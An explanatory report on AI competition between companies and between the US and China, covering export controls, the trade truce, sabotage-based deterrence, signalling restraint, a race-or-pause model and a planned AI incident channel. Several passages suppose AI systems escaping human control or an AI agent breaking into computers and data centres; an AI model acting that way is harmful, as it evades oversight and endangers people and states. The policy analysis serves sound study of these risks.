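Public officials responded instead. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack, and Alabama then opened an investigation, as The Information reported. The letter and the investigation both named the incident, so they were clearly responses to it. An official inquiry can establish what happened and may lead to penalties even if the company meant no harm. Unlike in the dispute over Cursor, the company cannot end it by making a deal with its rival.

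OpenAI's competitors had reason to be careful about exploiting the attack. Amodei wrote that every leading developer should act as if it had happened to them, and acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. Anthropic has since held early discussions with Hugging Face about becoming one of its evaluators.

### How fast companies respond

The table gives the time from each move to one response. Google raised an internal alarm, which the press reported in December 2022, before it announced Bard, and OpenAI raised one before it released GPT-5.2.

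| Move | Response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei proposes a slower pace | Other companies endorse it | Within 9 hours |
| Google releases Gemini 3 | OpenAI declares an internal alarm | 13 days |
| SpaceX completes its purchase of Cursor | OpenAI gives notice of a cutoff | 14 days |
| Press reports that OpenAI will buy Windsurf | Windsurf says Anthropic has cut its access | About 4 weeks |
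| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Google announces Bard | 68 days |
| Perplexity launches Comet | Amazon sues | 118 days |

Companies were fastest to issue statements and internal orders, and took months to release a new product or file a lawsuit. These response times depend partly on which date is treated as the rival's move. OpenAI had known since June that SpaceX was buying Cursor, and its response took about ten weeks if measured from then. The times also include the time each company took to decide, so they may be much longer than the response lag in the models.

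Dependence on a rival's services affected the kind of response more than its speed. Anthropic and OpenAI could withhold their models from Cursor, but Cursor could turn to other suppliers, and any company that stopped selling to it would have lost a customer. A supplier has more power over a tool that relies heavily on its models and cannot replace them quickly.

These few publicized cases are not enough to estimate how often companies escalate, because journalists report alarms, lawsuits and cancelled contracts but rarely cover a company that sees a new competitor and carries on as before. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor shows how counting such stories could mislead. Fortune named four companies whose coding agents the purchase threatened. OpenAI gave notice of a cutoff that it never carried out, Anthropic promised Cursor more computing power, and Microsoft and Google made no comparable public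 move.

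## States widening AI programmes and technology controls

A company can refuse to supply a rival, but a government can also forbid firms in other countries from supplying that rival. In the autumn of 2025, the United States and China each extended such controls, ten days apart. A month later, they agreed to suspend the new rules for a year.

### Two rules with a long reach

The US Commerce Department keeps lists of foreign companies that exporters may not freely supply. A listed company could get round the restrictions by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. On 29 September 2025 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the Affiliates Rule, which it said would close such loopholes, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The rule applied a listed company's restrictions to any foreign firm in which it held at least 50 per cent. Listed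 owners' stakes were added together, so the rule also covered a firm owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another, according to National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*.

On 9 October China's commerce ministry extended its controls on rare earths, metals that come mostly from China and are used in magnets, motors and electronics. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. The ministry would decide case by case on applications for use in advanced chips or in AI with military potential. It cited national security and said that foreign organisations had been passing on Chinese rare earths for military use.

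Three days later the ministry also complained about the Affiliates Rule, which it said affected thousands of Chinese companies. The complaint makes the Chinese controls look like retaliation, though rules this detailed probably took longer than ten days to draft, so China may have prepared them earlier and waited for an occasion to issue them.

On 10 October President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November. About a week later senior officials held a video call, and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that things had "de-escalated". KBS World's *Top Economic Policymakers from US, China Hold Talks ahead of Leaders’ Summit* reported that he expected to meet his Chinese counterpart in Malaysia to prepare for a summit. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. The United States suspended the Affiliates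 Rule for a year from 10 November, and the new tariff never took effect. China suspended its October controls but kept its rare-earth licensing rules from April 2025.

### When the year ran out

In late September 2026 Bessent announced that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027. Exporters still had to wait for the formal change, which BIS published on 9 November, one day before the Affiliates Rule would have returned, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) noted that BIS gave no substantive reason for the extension and could bring the rule back without further notice.

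A week later, on 16 November, the United States widened its controls again, announcing that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule was meant to stop Chinese firms from using such chips in other countries' data centres, and it exempted companies based in the United States. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, it took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

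China could easily have carried out that threat by letting another suspension expire in late November. This one covered a December 2024 ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which have civilian and military uses. China instead extended the suspension to 27 January 2027, according to UA.News' *China extends US export restriction suspension until January 27*, so the truce survived a new American widening for the time being.

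### Why the exchange stopped

American manufacturers need Chinese rare earths, and Chinese AI companies want American chips. This mutual dependence gave both governments a reason to stop, but it existed before September 2025 and had not kept either from starting. It also made their threats powerful. Dependence better explains which measures each side holds in reserve. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* said that bringing back the rare-earth controls would end the truce, and China did not bring them back. Washington, however, tightened its chip controls despite needing the metals.

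The measures were also easy to reverse, which made them as easy to restart as to stop but gave neither government a reason to do so. Either government could suspend a rule by publishing a notice, and nobody had died enforcing one. The chip rule of November 2026 is just as easy to suspend, yet the United States let it take effect. The American and Iranian blockades around Hormuz were reversible too, and both resumed within a month.

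The two sides stopped largely because of losses they expected, before most of those losses arrived. American share prices fell sharply on 10 October 2025, but the tariff was not due until November, and much of the foreign reach of the Chinese controls was not due to take effect until December. The chip rule is only one further case, but it fits this explanation, because its immediate burden falls on Chinese firms and on data centres in other countries, which gives Washington less reason to hurry.

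The two leaders were already due to attend a summit in South Korea at the end of October. The date gave officials a deadline, and each leader could present the other's suspension as a win. But Trump had said on 10 October that there seemed to be no reason to meet Xi, so the planned summit did not commit him to a meeting. Later meetings had mixed effects. The truce extension came around Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, while the Shenzhen meeting did not stop the chip rule. Trump reportedly did put off tougher limits, and told reporters that "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there". Leaders may also agree to meet because they have already decided to settle, in which case the meeting does not cause their restraint.

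Most plausibly, both governments wanted to stop because they expected losses, and reversible rules and a summit made stopping easy. One exchange is too little evidence to tell how much each factor mattered. In November 2026, however, Chinese rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*.

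### Deterrence by sabotage

Export controls can slow a rival's AI programme, but a government that feared the programme enough might try to sabotage it instead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the risk of sabotage already deters states from trying to dominate the world through AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

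"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence it calls mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that a state close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task, would either gain power over its rivals or lose control of the system. Rivals would want to prevent both. They could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on the computers training the system, then attack power supplies, and finally bomb the data centres. According to the paper, a state that expected this would not try to build superintelligence.

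For the threat to deter, rivals must be able to see how far a project has got. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold objected that this is harder than proponents of deterrence assume, because counting chips and data centres can miss a breakthrough in method or make an ordinary project look threatening. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that rivals can manage with imperfect information, since a large project involves many people and machines that spies can reach.

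A threshold also works only if rivals recognise it. Hendrycks and his colleagues pointed to the moment when AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves without people. But companies are automating that research gradually, and no step stands out like the river in Schelling's example. A state could therefore approach the threshold by salami tactics.

Sabotage may also only delay a state's AI programme, because the state can spread its computing over many sites, protect them and keep copies of its models. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the attacker could strike again and harder, but its most reliable option might then be to bomb a nuclear-armed country.

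Finally, the victim must limit its response. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the nuclear comparison in a 2025 commentary. Under mutual assured destruction, a state carries out its threat only after it has been attacked. With AI, it would have to strike first, based on a forecast, and the victim would still have its nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his colleagues proposed that states make clear in advance how they would escalate and build their data centres away from cities. Both steps could reduce the danger, but the victim could still choose to escalate.

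An invented example shows how these conditions depend on each other. Suppose B would lose 100 if A achieved dominance, and would lose 30 from A's retaliation if B sabotaged A's project. Let q be the chance that the project would succeed if left alone, and f the chance that sabotage would stop it. B gains by sabotaging the project if 100qf is greater than 30.

If sabotage works nine times in ten, B attacks once it puts A's chance of success above one in three. If sabotage works half the time, B needs to be more than 60 per cent sure that A will succeed. If it works less than three times in ten, B never attacks. More reliable sabotage therefore makes B's threat more believable, but it also makes B willing to attack on weaker evidence. When B correctly estimates A's chance of success at one in three, two in three of its attacks hit projects that would have failed anyway.

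Researchers disagree widely about how likely a state is to start such a war. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) place Hendrycks and his colleagues at the high end of the range and a 2025 article by Burdette and colleagues at the low end.

### Showing that an advantage is safe

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make a preventive attack less likely without giving up its lead in AI. Other states may fear that it would use powerful AI to destroy their independence, which Patell and Guest call "trampling". This fear alone could start a war, even if AI never gave anyone such power. Restraint would therefore serve American interests, because a war with another major power would badly harm even the winner.

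Private companies build the most capable American systems, but rivals may draw little distinction between those companies and the state. According to research that the paper cites, Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's success at the board game Go as evidence of American state power.

A promise is easy to make, so an aggressive state would make it too. The paper considers four kinds of cost that might make a promise more believable.

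| Type of cost | When the state pays | Does keeping the promise save it money or standing? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that it would be embarrassing to break |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | The expense of mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later | No | The upkeep of a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it gets back what it paid | A deposit of AI chips in another country |

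The paper's appendices give the payoffs in symbols, and the numbers here are invented. State A is about to gain an overwhelming advantage. It gets 50 from trampling B if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. B does not know which type A is. B can attack now, in which case each side loses 20, or wait. If B waits and A later tramples it, B loses 100. If A does not, both sides get 0. Without a signal, B waits only if it puts the chance that A is aggressive at 20 per cent or less.

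Suppose A pledges not to trample B, and breaking the pledge would lower A's payoff by 60. An aggressive A would get 50 − 60, or −10, by trampling B and 0 by holding back, so it holds back. B can safely wait without knowing which kind of state it faces. If breaking the pledge lowered A's payoff by only 40, an aggressive A would gain 10 by breaking it. Both kinds of state would make this weaker pledge to avoid being attacked, so B couldn't use it to tell them apart.

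A sunk cost does not help A show that it is restrained. A restrained A would accept a sunk cost of up to 20 to avoid a war in which it would lose 20. An aggressive A would accept up to 70, because peace saves it the same 20 and also lets it gain 50 later. An aggressive A would therefore accept any sunk cost that a restrained A would. The earlier mobilisation example worked because the honest side gained more from being believed, whereas here the lying side does. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

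A reducible cost works much like tied hands. If A puts up a deposit worth 60 that it would lose by trampling B, an aggressive A again does better by holding back. In the paper's version, A also loses the deposit if B attacks anyway, so A has to trust B to some extent.

The hardest problem is that AI could greatly increase the gains from trampling. If trampling were worth 500 to an aggressive A instead of 50, a penalty of 60 would no longer deter it. A state that dominated the world might not care about its reputation, and it might be able to take back its deposit by force. Patell and Guest suggest keeping AI chips indefinitely in a country the United States does not control and having American users work with them remotely. The host country could destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. Patell and Guest acknowledge that Washington would be very unlikely to accept this today.

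An aggressive government could also replace A's restrained one. By the paper's calculation, B will attack if the chance of this is above B's loss from war divided by its loss from being trampled, a threshold of 20 per cent with these numbers. But this is a problem only if the penalty is too small to restrain the new government. A penalty of 60 would restrain it unless it valued trampling at more than 60.

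More ambitious measures would make trampling physically difficult. The United States could, for instance, build weapons that fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would need to verify that the weapons worked this way and that no others existed, but the technology for doing so is still immature.

The paper offers more hope when the rival is unsure what will happen. Suppose B sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give anyone overwhelming power, a 60 per cent chance that A would get it first, and an 80 per cent chance that A would then abuse it. Multiplied together, these give a 24 per cent chance that A gains and abuses such power, so B attacks. If A's measures lowered the last figure to 50 per cent, the overall chance would fall to 15 per cent and B would wait. Several weak measures together might achieve that. The paper's suggestions include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty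 into the rules that AI models follow, and giving Congress more say over first strikes. Some measures could backfire, because other countries could take special rules for AI-derived weapons as a sign that the United States expected to have such weapons soon.

### When a pause is in a state's own interest

Critics of a moratorium on superintelligence often say that each state would do better by racing, whatever the other did. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model to test this claim. In the model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing improves a state's chance of getting superintelligence first, but a racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the system, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers.

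Winning safely is worth 1. Losing safely to the rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. If control is lost, both states lose C, which can be much more than 1. The parameter σ represents uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. The lower σ is, the more a small lead or a burst of speed decides the race.

The table gives one state's average payoff under the paper's formulas for two equally capable states, with W at 1 (the winner takes everything) and σ at 0.1. With these values, a state that races while its rival pauses wins about 82 per cent of the time.

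| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused, so the critics are right in this case. When C is 3, each state prefers to do what its rival does, so whether it pauses depends on whether it trusts the rival to pause. When C is 10, each state prefers to pause even if its rival races, so a mutual pause requires no trust. With these settings, the shift from the first case to the second comes at a C of about 1.6, and the shift from the second to the third at about 8.9.

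Both thresholds fall if winning matters less. They drop to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of a safe win. Greater uncertainty also lowers them, because racing then gives a smaller advantage. Doubling σ to 0.2 while W stays at 1 reduces them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

The results change when one state has a clear lead. With a capability gap of 0.2 and the original settings, the leader would win about 88 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. If C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it has little to gain by taking risks, while the weaker state races to overtake it. Above 3.6, the weaker state finds the danger too great and also pauses.

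The paper argues that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, and cites open letters, opinion polls and the declaration that 28 countries signed at a British summit in 2023. This evidence suggests that concern has grown, but it does not measure C, and governments may not share the public's worry. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its contributors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe.

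"Pausing" in the model is also weaker than the word usually implies, because when both states pause, one of them still wins and collects a payoff of 1. The choice is in effect between hasty and careful development. The table's figures would not apply to a lasting ban, since it would have no winner.

The model's states also move only once, so neither can watch the other, answer a breach or return to pausing after a mistake. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the ability to respond sustains pacing between companies. Roussel and colleagues expect that, in a longer game, states would pause until they had less to gain from further safety work than from getting ahead of the rival. They leave that version to later research, along with cases in which the states disagree about C. As with companies that disagree about the risk, one state's optimism could lead both to race.

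### The US-China dialogue and incident channel

American and Chinese officials have discussed the dangers of AI since 2023, with limited success. At a meeting in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation treated warnings about runaway AI as theoretical and turned the conversation to American export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, thought Beijing saw any American proposal for limits as a trap. The two countries still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed both governments.

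After Xi's visit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which say nearly the same thing, except that Washington called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing called them the AI Dialogue. Neither government explained how the channel would work. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the channel had no starting date and that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other.

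Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger for using the planned channel would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on when to notify each other. The channel could matter most if either side took sabotage seriously. An agent that broke into a Chinese data centre by accident might look like the start of an American attack, and a quick message could help prevent retaliation. But Beijing would have to believe the message, which a government that really was attacking could also send.

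On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue should help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Explaining how to test a model reveals less than explaining how to build one, so sharing test methods may be an easier first step than limiting development.

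Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on minimum safety measures but did not specify them. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This commitment goes well beyond the 2024 nuclear agreement, but it is only a statement of intent. Neither side has an obvious way to check what happens in the other's command posts.

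Both governments had planned for officials to hold a separate session of the dialogue in November, but it is unclear whether they did, or whether the incident channel is working yet. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December, a few weeks before the trade truce is due to end.
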